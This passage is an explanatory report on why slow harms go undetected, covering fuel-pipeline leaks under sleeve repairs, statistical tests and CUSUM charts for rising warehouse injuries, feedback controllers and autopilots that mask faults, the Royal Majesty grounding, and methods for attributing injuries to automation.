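Most of the testing was done in places the fuel had already left. Verdantas' *Site Characterization Work Plan* (2025), which consultants wrote for Sunoco, explains that the fuel sank through a thin layer of soil into cracks in the bedrock, then moved along them toward wells, drawn partly by the wells' pumps. Some of the wells with floating fuel were about 1,000 feet from the leak. Even in late January 2025, more than 1,000 gas readings along the pipeline showed no widespread contamination, but a clean reading at the surface meant only that there was little vapor at that spot.

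The pressure test was also unlikely to detect the leak. At 13 gallons a day, the leak would have released about 2.2 gallons in four hours. If the closed section was ten miles long, it held nearly 400,000 gallons, and losing 2.2 gallons would have lowered the pressure by less than one pound per square inch, from a normal operating pressure of about 1,100. Cooling the fuel by a hundredth of a degree Fahrenheit would have lowered the pressure by about as much. These are rough estimates that depend on the length of the section. Sunoco reported the results as "within acceptable limits", but for the November test it did not tell PHMSA what the limits were.

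The complaints were better evidence than any of these tests, especially when considered together. If people in a neighborhood normally reported petroleum in their water once in ten years, the chance of three more reports within 14 months of the first would be about 1 in 4,000. This assumes the reports were independent, which they may not have been, because neighbors talk to one another. Still, Sunoco investigated the complaints mostly one at a time, and a negative result for one house did little to explain another household's complaint a few weeks later.

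In PHMSA's *Consent Order and Consent Agreement* (2025), Sunoco agreed to use the complaints and its control-room data to work out when the leak began. It also agreed to evaluate its leak detection system.

#### When Sunoco fitted the sleeve

The drip came from a *Type A sleeve*, a steel jacket that strengthens a damaged pipe but isn't built to hold in fuel if the pipe underneath cracks. Preliminary tests showed a 2.5-inch crack at a dent under the sleeve.

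Sources disagree about the sleeve's age. PHMSA dates it to 1995, but Senator Steve Santarsiero's *Upper Makefield Sunoco Pipeline Leak Timeline* says that Energy Transfer sleeved the pipe in May 2022 and that later analysis traced the leak to that work. The 1995 date is more credible. PHMSA gives it for the exact sleeve that leaked, which it identifies by position on the line, and says that at least 44 other sleeves on the line date from the late 1980s and early 1990s. The timeline cites a newspaper report of a 2022 repair in the township, which could have been a different job. But the year isn't certain, because WHYY's *Federal regulator requires Energy Transfer to inspect, repair pipelines* (2026) reports that Energy Transfer could not find the sleeve's repair records.

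The date affects where inspectors should look next. A leak about 16 months after a repair would suggest recent poor workmanship. A sleeve that held for about 28 years before the first complaint suggests slower deterioration, which could also affect the other old sleeves.

#### How small the leak was

Sunoco estimated the loss at 156 barrels, or 6,552 gallons. That averages about 13 gallons a day over the 494 days between the first complaint PHMSA recorded and the leak's discovery. The leak's start date is unknown and could be earlier. Verdantas says Sunoco based the 156 barrels on the leak rate it observed, so the daily figure isn't an independent measurement of how much escaped and may partly repeat the drip rate the crew saw when they dug up the pipe.

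PHMSA doesn't give the line's flow or its alarm threshold, but the pipe's dimensions allow an estimate. Fuel moving at three feet a second through a pipe this size would be about 1.9 million gallons a day. A 1% threshold would then be about 19,000 gallons a day, more than 1,400 times Sunoco's estimate of the leak. Even if the true leak was ten times that estimate, the threshold would have been over 140 times the leak.

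Averaging wouldn't have helped, because with the same random errors as in the table above, detecting a loss of 13 gallons a day would take more than 500 years of readings. Temperature changes alone would obscure the leak in any shorter comparison. The whole line holds about 4 million gallons, and cooling by one degree Fahrenheit shrinks that volume by about 2,000 gallons, as much as the estimated leak would release in five months.

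A small leak can do a lot of damage. Wojnovich told the Inquirer that testers measured 12.5 feet of jet fuel floating in the family's well. In a well six inches across, that would be only about 18 gallons. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Feds say Sunoco hazardous pipeline leaked fuel in Bucks Co* reported that at least six wells tested positive for hydrocarbons and that contamination in four exceeded drinking-water standards. Lavelle's *A Pipeline Giant That Spilled Jet Fuel in Bucks County* reported in September 2026 that prosecutors had not charged Energy Transfer.

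In its announcement of the consent order, *USDOT Issues Safety Order for Upper Makefield Township Pipeline Leak* (2025), PHMSA required improvements so that Sunoco would identify any similar leak "immediately". A better flow balance can't detect a drip of this size that quickly. Sensors beside the old sleeves or regular tests of nearby wells might detect one sooner. PHMSA now advises extra leak detection at Type A sleeve repairs because control-room data and pressure tests may miss leaks there, according to a summary of its January 2026 bulletin by PolicyRisk (2026).

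In September 2026, PHMSA ordered Energy Transfer to inspect its pipelines after the company found a 600-gallon leak at another failed sleeve, this time in Michigan. According to WHYY, the agency cited the company's "apparent inability" to detect both leaks and concluded that there was a "system-wide risk" of more.

### The Huntersville leak

On August 14, 2020, two teenagers riding all-terrain vehicles through a nature preserve in Huntersville, North Carolina, found a puddle of gasoline from a 40-inch pipeline owned by Colonial Pipeline, the largest fuel pipeline company in the country. WUNC's *Colonial Pipeline raises estimate of Huntersville gasoline spill* reports that Colonial later dated the failure to July 27, so the line had leaked for 18 days. It lost at least 2 million gallons, or about 111,000 a day. As at Twin Oaks, a crack had opened under a Type A sleeve.

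Colonial first estimated the spill at about 63,000 gallons. The estimate rose to 354,060 gallons by November 2020, 1.2 million by January 2021, and 2 million in July 2022. According to the North Carolina Department of Environmental Quality's *Colonial Pipeline Spill Information*, cleanup crews had recovered more than 2 million gallons by January 2026, which suggests that the true loss was somewhat larger. The department has found no contamination in drinking-water wells.

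Colonial's system could detect leaks as small as 3% of flow, which Soraghan calculates as 1.8 million gallons a day at the line's capacity. The entire 18-day spill was only slightly larger than a single day's leak at that rate.

| | Twin Oaks | Huntersville |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated loss per day | 13 gallons | 111,000 gallons |
| Flow per day | 1.9 million gallons (assumed) | 60 million gallons (capacity) |
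| Loss as a share of flow | 0.0007% | 0.19% |
| Alarm threshold per day | 19,000 gallons (assuming 1%) | 1.8 million gallons (3%) |
| Threshold divided by loss | about 1,400 | about 16 |
| First sign | Residents smelled fuel | Teenagers found a puddle |

The Huntersville leak released fuel more than 8,000 times as fast as the Twin Oaks leak, but neither reached the alarm threshold on its pipeline. Whether a flow-based alarm detects a leak depends on how large the leak is relative to the pipeline's flow and the errors in measuring that flow. On a big enough pipeline, a leak can therefore cause a spill of historic size without triggering the alarm.

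The meters already on the line may have been able to detect the Huntersville leak, unlike the drip at Twin Oaks. If the 3% threshold was three standard deviations of an hourly reading, and the errors were random, averaging the readings over 11 days would have been enough to detect it. But a constant error of 0.2% between the meters could have hidden it. Colonial later used its operating data to estimate how much gasoline had escaped, so the records seem to have contained some trace of the leak. By then the analysts knew when it had started, which makes such a trace much easier to find.

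Colonial also flew over the route at least once a week. A crew passed over the site two days before the leak was discovered and saw no gasoline or dead plants. Flights can find a leak only after the fuel reaches the surface or kills vegetation, so frequent checks don't guarantee early detection.

### How long it takes to detect a rise in injuries

Injury counts also vary when nothing has changed. Suppose a warehouse normally has 10 recordable injuries a month, about what Amazon's 2024 rate would produce among 2,000 full-time workers. Managers raise the work rate, and injuries rise 20%, to an average of 12 a month. If injuries happen independently, the standard deviation of a monthly count is the square root of its average, or about 3 here. The increase of two injuries a month is therefore smaller than the usual month-to-month variation.

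A safety manager can work out how long to wait before the injury total is convincing evidence of a rise. Let *m* be the number of injuries expected during the wait at the old rate, and *d* the proportional rise, here 0.2. To keep the chance of a false alarm from random variation to about 5%, the manager sets the alarm level at m + 1.645√m.

After the rise, the expected total is m(1 + d), with a standard deviation of √(m(1 + d)). For an 80% chance of an alarm, this new expected total has to be 0.84 standard deviations above the alarm level, which gives:

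md = 1.645√m + 0.84√(m(1 + d))

Dividing both sides by d√m and then squaring them gives the number of expected injuries needed:

m = (1.645 + 0.84√(1 + d))² / d²

For a 20% rise, this is about 165. A warehouse with 10 injuries a month would have to wait about 16 months, and during that time 33 more people would be injured than at the old rate. The wait depends heavily on the size of the rise:

| Rise in injuries | Expected injuries needed | Wait at 10 a month | Extra injuries during the wait |
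|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 638 | 5 years | 64 |
| 20% | 165 | 16 months | 33 |
| 50% | 29 | 3 months | 14 |
| 100% | 8 | 24 days | 8 |

The last row is only a rough guide because the formula becomes less accurate when the numbers are small.

A warehouse with one injury a month would take nearly 14 years to detect a 20% rise. By then it would have had about 33 extra injuries, as many as a larger warehouse would have before detecting the same percentage rise. This number depends on the size of the rise, not the size of the warehouse. At the smaller warehouse, though, most of the workers may have left before the rise is detected.

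Small, steady harm is harder to detect than a large change. A manager can detect a doubling of injuries within a month but needs five years of data to detect a 10% rise.

#### Assumptions behind the calculation

The calculation assumes the old rate is known exactly. If the manager has to estimate it from an earlier period of equal length, each period must be long enough to expect about 320 injuries. At 10 injuries a month, that means more than two and a half years of records before the change and as many after it.

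It also assumes that the rise happens all at once and then stays constant, and that hours worked don't change. In practice hours do change, so the manager should compare injuries per hour worked. Clinics and managers must also keep recording injuries the same way, including how they divide them between categories such as lost-time and restricted-duty.

Injuries aren't always independent either. A few events like the bear repellent release at Robbinsville would make monthly counts vary much more than the formula allows. Gradual strain is less likely to injure many people on the same day, but workers may report pain around the same time after a safety meeting or a news story.

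The manager must also choose the waiting period in advance and test the total once, at the end. Testing each month separately at the 5% level gives about a 56% chance of at least one false alarm in 16 months. Even when carried out as planned, the single test misses one in five real 20% rises.

### Combining data from many sites

A company with 100 warehouses, each with 10 injuries a month, expects 1,000 injuries a month. If injuries rise by 20% at all of them, the company reaches 165 expected injuries in about five days. By then the rise has still caused about 33 extra injuries, but that is only about one for every three warehouses. Somebody at headquarters could notice the rise in those five days, although no local manager could.

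Detecting small, steady losses requires data like the weekly figures that Reveal obtained from Amazon. Small firms can't do this alone, but a regulator, an insurer or a trade association could combine their records.

Combining sites works badly if harm has risen at only a few of them. Suppose only 10 of the 100 warehouses install robots, and injuries there rise by 20%. Across the whole company, injuries rise by only 2%, and detecting that takes more than 15 months, almost as long as detecting the 20% rise at a single warehouse. Combining only the ten sites with robots reduces the wait to about 50 days.

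An analyst should group sites that introduced the same change, such as the same robots, software or quota, and should choose the groups before looking at the injuries. With 100 warehouses and several ways to group them, someone who searches long enough will find a group whose injury rate is high by chance.

### Adding up small excesses with a CUSUM chart

Waiting 16 months to look at one total is awkward, and people may not know when the rise began. In 1954, the British statistician E. S. Page introduced a better method, the cumulative sum chart, or *CUSUM*. It keeps a running total of how far each month's count is above a reference value. Months below the reference reduce the total, but never below zero, so a long run of good months doesn't cancel a later rise.

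The reference value lies between the old average and the average the manager wants to detect. For 10 and 12 injuries a month, it is (12 − 10) / ln(12/10), or about 11. A month with 11 injuries is about equally probable under either average, so it shouldn't count as evidence for either. The running total tends to fall by one a month, stopping at zero, while the average stays at 10, and to grow by one a month once the average rises to 12.

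In this example, injuries have just risen to an average of about 12, and the alarm level is 15:

| Month | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries | 13 | 9 | 14 | 12 | 15 | 10 | 13 | 14 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Running total | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 12 | 13 | 15 |

The alarm sounds in month 11, although no single month looks unusual. The highest count is 15, and a warehouse that averages 10 a month will reach 15 or more about once a year by chance.

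Choosing the alarm level involves the same compromise as for a pipeline. These are approximate averages for the warehouse with 10 injuries a month:

| Alarm level | Time between false alarms | Time to detect a 20% rise | Extra injuries by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 years | 9 months | 17 |
| 15 | 11–12 years | 13 months | 27 |
| 20 | 32 years | 18 months | 36 |

A manager who judged each month separately would have to set the alarm at 19 injuries to have as few false alarms as the chart with a level of 15. Detecting the rise would then take about 27 months on average, twice as long as with the chart. The chart detects bigger changes sooner. If injuries doubled to 20 a month, it would usually sound the alarm within two or three months.

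The right alarm level depends partly on what happens after an alarm. If an alarm only sends someone to the warehouse to talk to workers, a false alarm every four years is a minor burden, and the lowest level makes sense. A higher level is more reasonable if an alarm stops production. (Whether to act before the evidence is conclusive is a separate decision.) More charts also produce more false alarms. With 100 warehouses and a level of 15, headquarters would get one about every six weeks.

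The same method works for pipelines. An operator can add up the unexplained loss above a reference value from hour to hour, so that several days of small losses trigger an alarm even if no single hour's loss would. The method can't correct for a constant meter error, and it wouldn't have found the Twin Oaks drip.

### Baselines that absorb the harm

Many monitoring systems update their baseline automatically, so nobody has to adjust it for seasons, new staff or aging meters. But software can't determine from the counts alone whether a gradual change is harmless.

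Suppose the warehouse's CUSUM chart uses the average of the previous 12 months as its baseline and sets the reference value 10% higher. When injuries rise from 10 to 12 a month, the chart at first works as intended. But each month, higher counts replace older ones and raise the baseline. Within six months the reference value is about 12, the same as the new average. By then the running total has typically gained only about 3, far short of an alarm level of 15. After a year, the baseline is 12 and the reference value is about 13, so the chart treats the two extra injuries that still happen each month as normal.

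A slower rise might never trigger the alarm. If injuries increase by 1% a month, each month's expected count is only about 7% above the previous year's average, below the 10% allowance. The gap stays at about 7% even as injuries double in less than six years.

If pipeline software automatically adjusts for apparent meter drift, it will treat a leak that grows slowly enough as drift and subtract the lost fuel from its calculation.

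A fixed baseline prevents this. A manager should measure it before the change, again as injuries per hour worked. Anyone who later revises the baseline should record the date, the reason and the old value. An operator who recalibrates a meter should likewise check it against an independent standard, not against the other meter on a line that may be leaking.

An automatically updated baseline is still useful for detecting sudden changes, since a recent average reflects current conditions better than one from ten years ago. A warehouse can therefore chart its injuries against two baselines, one that updates and one fixed at the year before the robots arrived. If only the chart with the fixed baseline triggers an alarm, injuries have probably been rising too slowly for the updating one to detect.

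## Checking for deterioration that automatic control conceals

A temperature alarm is of little use if a controller keeps the temperature steady while the equipment wears out. The readings people care about most in an automated plant are often controlled this way, so anyone looking for deterioration also has to check what the controllers are doing to keep those readings steady.

### How feedback control hides a fault

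A feedback controller repeatedly compares a measurement, such as the temperature of the liquid leaving a heater, with the *set point*, the target value for that measurement. The controller opens the steam valve a little if the liquid is too cold and closes it a little if the liquid is too hot. Most industrial controllers keep moving the valve as long as any difference remains, so the measurement eventually settles at the set point.

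The controller responds the same way whatever causes the difference between the measured and set temperatures. If scale builds up inside the heater and less heat gets through, the valve opens further and the temperature stays normal. The fault shows only in how far the valve is open. A better controller hides the fault more completely. A simpler one, which opens the valve in proportion to the temperature error, needs a larger error to hold the valve further open, so the temperature would fall slightly as the scale thickened.

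*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes this problem in process plants. Sudden breakdowns are relatively easy to identify, but automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting its effects until the trend is beyond control. This supports the claim that slow failures are harder to detect than sudden ones, at least for people who watch only the controlled measurement.

### A heater that loses 2% a month

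Suppose a heater warms a liquid from 60°F to 160°F with its steam valve half open. Scale reduces heat transfer by 2% a month, and the opening the valve needs is inversely proportional to heat transfer. After *n* months, the opening is:

opening = 50% / 0.98ⁿ

The valve is fully open when 0.98ⁿ falls to one half, which takes ln 2 / −ln 0.98, or about 34 months. Until then the liquid leaves at exactly 160°F. After that the controller has nothing left to give, and the temperature falls:

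| Month | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 | 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valve opening | 50% | 56% | 64% | 72% | 81% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Temperature | 160°F | 160°F | 160°F | 160°F | 160°F | 160°F | 157°F | 146°F |

An alarm set five degrees below the set point would sound in about month 37. A plot of the valve's monthly average opening would show the first sign of deterioration in month 5, if a change of five percentage points were enough to stand out from ordinary variation. Detection would then take five months instead of three years, with no new instrument, because the controller already sets the valve's position.

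The unused half of the valve's travel is the heater's safety margin. The opening grows by about 2% of its current size each month, so it doubles, from half to fully open, in 34 months. A forecast that ignored this compounding and extended a straight line through the first six months would have the valve reaching its limit in month 47, more than a year too late.

In real valves, steam flow is rarely proportional to the opening, and the opening also changes for harmless reasons. If the liquid arrives at 40°F in winter instead of 60°F, it needs 20% more heat, and the valve has to open to 60% even in a clean heater. An engineer should therefore compare the opening with what it was when the heater was clean, at a similar flow and inlet temperature. A baseline that updates automatically every few months would include the effect of the scale and so hide it, just as such a baseline can hide a slow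 rise in injuries.

### A fuel leak that an autopilot balanced

An airline crew met the same problem. Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, quotes the captain's account from NASA's file of voluntary safety reports. Shortly after the airplane leveled off at 35,000 feet, the second officer noticed that the number 3 fuel tank was losing fuel, although all three engines were drawing from the number 2 tank. The captain sent the second officer to look at the wing from the cabin, and then saw that the control wheel had turned to the right. When the first officer switched off the autopilot, the airplane tended to roll. Fuel was pouring from the wing, and the two sides were about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

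The autopilot had been turning the wheel to keep the wings level, much as the heater's controller opens its valve. Three people could see the wheel, but none noticed its position until a fuel gauge reading led them to look. Norman later took part in an informal replay in a NASA simulator, where the second officer also failed to notice the wheel, despite having read the report of the original incident. One informal trial is weak evidence, but it suggests that displaying the controller's effort may not be enough to make people notice it.

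Norman blames the accident on the automation giving the crew too little feedback, not on automation itself. A human copilot who had to keep correcting would probably have mentioned it, and Norman thinks an autopilot should also report when it is compensating more than usual. Designers leave this out because the autopilot works well without it.

Norman also describes a case without automation, which suggests that a silent colleague can hide trouble as well as a silent machine can. In 1979, a commuter airplane crashed on Cape Cod after its captain became incapacitated. The first officer didn't realize it, partly because this captain rarely answered anyway. When United Airlines had captains feign subtle incapacitation during simulated landings, a quarter of the aircraft hit the ground.

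### When the controller runs out of room

Norman's other example fits the argument less well. In February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power in its outer right engine over the Pacific. As Norman tells it, the autopilot compensated until it could no longer keep the airplane stable, and by then the crew had no time to work out the cause. But according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the flight engineer had already told the captain that the engine had failed. The crew knew about the fault but lost track of how the airplane was responding to it.

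The autopilot could steer with the panels on the wings but not with the rudder. As the airplane kept losing speed, the captain switched off the autopilot to lower the nose faster. The airplane rolled further to the right and fell from about 41,000 feet to 9,500 feet before he regained control. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured. The NTSB blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine and failure to monitor the instruments, and listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing cause.

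Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, call this kind of handover a "bumpy transfer of control". The automation compensates silently until it is close to its limit, so people take over late and unprepared. Woods and Sarter recommend displays that show when the automation is having trouble or nearing the end of its range. Woods and Branlat, in *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, call the broader pattern *decompensation*, in which a system uses up its capacity to adapt as disturbances mount.

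Woods and Sarter prefer warnings that escalate in stages, although Bainbridge's advice that automatic systems "should fail obviously" might seem to call for a single alarm at the limit. They say that simple thresholds often come too late or too early, and that a sound every time the automation acts would soon become a nuisance. On the heater, an opening of 60% could put the valve on a weekly list, 75% could prompt an order to clean the heater, and 90% could sound an alarm in the control room. The valve would reach these openings in about months 9, 20 and 29. The alarm would leave only five months to clean the heater, which may be too short if the plant can do so only during a yearly shutdown.

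Poorly designed help can also hinder operators. A re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents, cited in a presentation by Woods (2025), found that automated systems can interfere with the flight crew's work. This is a reason to send early signs of slow harm in a plant to the maintenance department rather than to an operator who is already dealing with something urgent.

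### When the controller holds the wrong value

In the heater example, the liquid really was at 160°F for 34 months. A drifting sensor is worse, because the controller then faithfully holds the wrong value. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026), which deals with a device that uses electric current to split water into hydrogen and oxygen, expresses this in one line:

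measured current = true current + sensor fault + random noise

The controller brings the *measured* current to the set point, so the true current settles, on average, at the set point minus the sensor fault.

Suppose the heater stays clean, but its thermometer reads half a degree lower each month. After a year, the display still shows 160°F, but the liquid is at 166°F. The valve has opened only from 50% to 53% to supply the 6% more heat. The five-point rise in valve opening that revealed the scale in month 5 would not appear until month 20, when the liquid would be 10 degrees too hot. The extra heat could be speeding up corrosion in a pipe downstream while the records showed a steady 160°F.

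### The grounding of the *Royal Majesty*

NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) reconstructs the best-documented case of a controller following a wrong measurement. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at noon on June 9, 1995, with 1,509 people on board. About 52 minutes later, the cable to its GPS antenna worked loose, and within half an hour the satellite signal was gone for good. The receiver switched to *dead reckoning*, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed.

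The receiver chirped for one second and put the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a small screen in the chart room, behind the main console. It could also trigger a loud external alarm, but the installer had never connected one. The receiver marked its data as invalid, but a different company had built the autopilot and hadn't programmed it to check that mark, so the autopilot steered by the estimate as if it came from satellites.

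The estimate did not account for wind and waves, which pushed the ship west-southwest. The error grew by only about half a nautical mile an hour. At 10:25 p.m. on June 10, more than 33 hours after the first loss of signal, the ship ran aground on a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

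#### Checks that seemed to confirm the course

The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they copied the coordinates from the same GPS receiver. An alarm was supposed to sound if the GPS position and the autopilot's own estimate differed by more than 200 meters. Once the receiver was also estimating the position, the two estimates agreed almost exactly because both used the same compass and speed readings. The captain came to the bridge several times, looked at the chart and the electronic map, and saw the ship plotted on its planned route.

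At about 6:45 p.m., a radar target appeared when and where the chief officer expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston shipping lanes, which seemed to confirm the ship's position. The glare of the setting sun kept the officer from seeing the target itself. The NTSB thinks it was a different buoy, marking a wreck about 17 miles west of the lanes, so the match was probably coincidence. The second officer never found the next buoy but told the captain it had been sighted, because the officer had "checked the GPS and was on track".

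Bainbridge had warned 12 years earlier that making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee their attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The ship's officers apparently did this for a day and a half, reading coordinates off a screen that also displayed the warning letters.

#### Signs from independent sources

A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, showed the correct position at the grounding site, and investigators found no evidence that it had malfunctioned on the voyage. The chief officer testified to comparing it with the GPS at 5 and 6 p.m. and finding a difference of about a mile, but the ship was far off course by then, so such a small difference is hard to explain. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

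Lookouts reported red lights to the second officer, and later blue and white water ahead. The officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. The ship's depth alarm was still set to 0 meters, the setting for harbors. At its usual 3 meters, it might have given as much as 40 minutes' warning.

A machine at the back of the bridge had been printing evidence of the fault almost from the start. It took its data from the GPS receiver, and after the signal failed it repeatedly recorded courses of 197 and 0 degrees while the ship steered about 336, and its speed reading was always exactly 12.7 knots. A reading that never varies should raise suspicion in a plant as well as on a ship.

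#### What carries over to a plant

This was a transport accident, and its error built up over a day and a half rather than months or years, but the control loop was the same as in the heater with the drifting sensor. The planned route was the set point, the GPS position was the measurement, and the autopilot steered until the two agreed. The GPS receiver corresponds to the heater's thermometer, and the rudder to its steam valve.

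Monitoring the controller's effort would not have helped here, because the autopilot had stopped correcting for wind and current and was, if anything, working less. The crew needed a second source of information that didn't depend on the first. The NTSB recommended that ships carry independent position receivers, with software that compares them and warns the crew when their readings differ. It also recommended that critical alarms continue until someone silences them.

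The accident is mixed evidence on whether slow failures are hard to detect. The officers missed the drift for more than 33 hours, but a sign of the problem was on the receiver's screen from the first hour. The NTSB suggests that three and a half years of reliable service had led the officers to believe they didn't need a second source.

### Checks on a drifting sensor

#### Redundant sensors

The simplest check is to install a second thermometer beside the first and track the difference between their readings. Suppose each one's daily average varies randomly with a standard deviation of half a degree. The difference has a standard deviation of about 0.7 degrees, so an alarm set at three standard deviations would sound when the readings were about 2.1 degrees apart. If only one thermometer drifts, by half a degree a month, the alarm would sound after just over four months.

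Two sensors can show that one is wrong, but not which one. With three, a controller can use the middle reading, which protects it from any single bad sensor. Neither method works if the sensors drift together. Two thermometers of the same model, bought together and sitting in the same hot liquid, may age similarly, so their readings would still agree as both became inaccurate. It is safer to use different types, or to calibrate them in different months against a reference outside the plant.

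#### Mass and energy balances

Matter and energy are conserved, so an engineer can check one instrument against several others. The second officer with the fuel leak did this informally, reasoning that a tank feeding no engine should not be losing fuel.

In the heater, the heat given up by the steam should equal the heat gained by the liquid plus the heat that escapes. If the outlet thermometer reads 6 degrees low, the steam supplies enough heat to warm the liquid by 106 degrees, but the inlet and outlet thermometers show a rise of only 100. If the flow meters and the estimate of escaping heat are together accurate to about 3%, the mismatch would begin to become noticeable after about six months, when the outlet thermometer was 3 degrees off.

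A balance is less sensitive than a good second thermometer, but it uses instruments of different kinds, which are less likely to fail together. However, a bad steam meter produces the same mismatch as a bad thermometer, so the engineer has to calibrate each instrument to find the fault.

#### Periodic manual operation

Switching off the automatic control can reveal what it was compensating for, as it did for the crew with the fuel leak. Bainbridge suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift to keep their skills from fading. An operator who regularly works the valve by hand may also notice that it has to be opened further than it did last year.

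Holding the heater's valve still for an hour would not reveal the scale, because the temperature would fall by less than a tenth of a degree a day. A better test is to return the valve to its original half-open position at the original flow. After a year of scale buildup, the liquid would settle at about 138°F instead of 160°F. The lower temperature would spoil the product, so the test is best done before a planned shutdown.

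Manual operation doesn't reveal a drifting sensor if the operator relies on the same sensor. Switching to manual can also be dangerous. The China Airlines 747 rolled further after its captain switched off the autopilot, and some chemical reactors are unstable without their controllers. Operators should use this check while the controller still has plenty of range left, not to investigate a system already near its limit.

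### Detecting faults while the controller runs

Researchers are therefore looking for ways to detect hidden faults without turning the controller off. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) simulates the Tennessee Eastman process, a chemical plant whose reactor can't run stably without control. The researchers slightly disturb one of the plant's flows and compare how the rest of the plant responds under three conditions, with ten runs of each.

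Two of the conditions would be easy to confuse from a valve trend. In one, the controllers hold selected readings near their set points, but the plant's response to its valves has changed substantially. In the other, the cooling valve moves to offset an outside temperature disturbance, and the plant stays the same. A good method should raise an alarm only in the first case. This is like telling scale from a cold winter in the heater, but in a plant where many valves affect one another. Thirty simulated runs are a start, but a real plant's owner would also have to let someone deliberately disturb it.

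Another approach learns how the plant's measurements normally move together, then looks for unusual readings. *OperAItor* (2026), a framework that uses AI agents to keep chemical plants running despite faults, does this with two statistics, Q and T². Q rises when the measurements stop moving together as usual, and T² rises when they still move together but are unusually far from normal.

In one test, the researchers introduced a false pressure reading 15 minutes into the run. Q responded first, because the pressure no longer fitted the other measurements. T² responded more strongly at about 47 minutes, after the controllers had acted on the false reading and upset the plant. This order is encouraging because the inconsistency was visible before most of the consequences. Neither statistic gave a false alarm before the fault began in any of the four tests of this kind.

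Naming the fault was harder. In 20 other scenarios, all three diagnostic approaches the researchers compared included at least one true fault in their top three guesses. Most wrong first guesses involved faults with similar early symptoms, such as a blocked vent and a biased pressure sensor. *OperAItor* cautions that its examples don't establish perfect detection. The examples also unfold over minutes, so they don't show whether the monitor would detect a sensor that drifts over two years.

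The electrolyzer study tries to correct the fault as well as detect it. Its method estimates the sensor's error and adjusts the control so that the true current returns to the set point, without needing a detailed model of the device. The study uses a model only to simulate the electrolyzer for testing, so the method still needs to be tested on real hardware. The automatic correction also needs monitoring. If the software silently subtracts a larger sensor error each month, someone should plot that correction as they would plot the valve.

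Controllers that learn by trial and error could make deterioration harder to see on a plot. A conventional controller compensates for scale with one valve, but a learning controller with many settings might make slight changes to the steam valve, the liquid's flow rate and its preheating, so that no single trend looks alarming. This is an inference from how such controllers work, but it is a good reason to measure the heater's performance directly, for instance by calculating its heat transfer each week.

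Any monitor can itself depend on a bad sensor. In January 2021, the thrust of a Sriwijaya Air Boeing 737's two engines became unequal after takeoff from Jakarta, and the airplane crashed, killing all 62 people on board. FlightGlobal reports that the airplane had a monitor for this imbalance, which should have disconnected the automatic throttle. The monitor relied partly on the position of panels on the wings, and the investigators believe that a false position signal kept it from acting. Bainbridge had asked who notices when the alarm system isn't working. In a plant, a technician can check by occasionally feeding the monitor a small false reading under controlled conditions and seeing whether the alarm sounds.

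## Showing that the automated system is the cause

Investigators can examine the steel from a burst pipe, but a surgeon who repairs a warehouse picker's torn shoulder usually can't tell whether working with robots, age or sport damaged it. Showing that an automated system causes slow harm to workers therefore requires comparing groups of people, and these comparisons can mislead in several ways.

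### Why the cause of slow harm is hard to show

Suppose a warehouse has 5 strain injuries a year per 100 workers before robots arrive and 6.4 afterward, and nothing else has changed. The robots account for 1.4 of the 6.4 injuries, or 22%, but nobody can tell which ones. Even the 77% increase in non-severe injuries that Burtch and colleagues found at Amazon's robotic warehouses would mean that robots caused only about 44% of those injuries. Some courts ask whether a suspected cause was more likely than not responsible for a particular person's injury, and by this arithmetic the robots would have to at least double the injury rate. (The arithmetic leaves out workers who would have been injured eventually but were injured sooner because of the robots, so the true share may be higher.)

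Staff turnover hides part of the harm. If 10% of workers leave every month, only 28% of new hires are still there after a year and 8% after two. If the job takes two years to injure a shoulder, most workers will leave before that happens, and any later injury will be recorded in another employer's log or not at all. Workers whose bodies tolerate the job are also more likely to stay, so long-serving workers can look healthier than new ones even when the job is harmful.

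Late reporting puts injuries in the wrong period. If workers typically report a strain six months after it begins, most of the strains they report in the robots' first six months come from the old way of working.

Companies also don't choose sites for automation at random, so the warehouses that get robots might have had more injuries anyway.

A site that attracts attention because of a very bad year will often improve the next year, even if nobody changes anything. The Chronicle's *Hazardous by design* describes how Washington State inspectors went to Amazon's DuPont warehouse, which had the highest injury rate of any Amazon warehouse in the country, in November 2020, after Reveal's reporting. Amazon later said that the rate there fell in one year from 24 injuries per 100 workers to 14. Chance alone can't explain such a large drop. With about 1,000 workers, it means going from roughly 240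 injuries to 140, and a count of 240 has a standard deviation of only about 15. Amazon's safety improvements could explain the drop, but so could something temporary that made the first year so bad, such as an unusually inexperienced workforce.

### Designs that can separate the causes

#### Before and after, with comparison sites

A researcher can compare the change at sites that installed robots with the change at similar sites that didn't. Suppose injuries rise from 6 to 8 per 100 workers at the robotic sites and from 5 to 6 at the others over the same period. The increases are 2 and 1, so the estimated effect of the robots is 1 extra injury per 100 workers. The subtraction removes lasting differences between the sites and anything that affected all of them, such as a new recording rule.

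Comparing the change in injuries at sites with and without robots doesn't remove the effect of another change that happened only at the robotic sites, like a higher quota. The researcher should decide in advance whether the quota counts as part of the automated system. The comparison also assumes that, without robots, injuries would have changed by the same amount in both groups. Nobody can observe this directly, but the assumption is probably wrong if injury trends in the two groups had already differed for years before the robots arrived.

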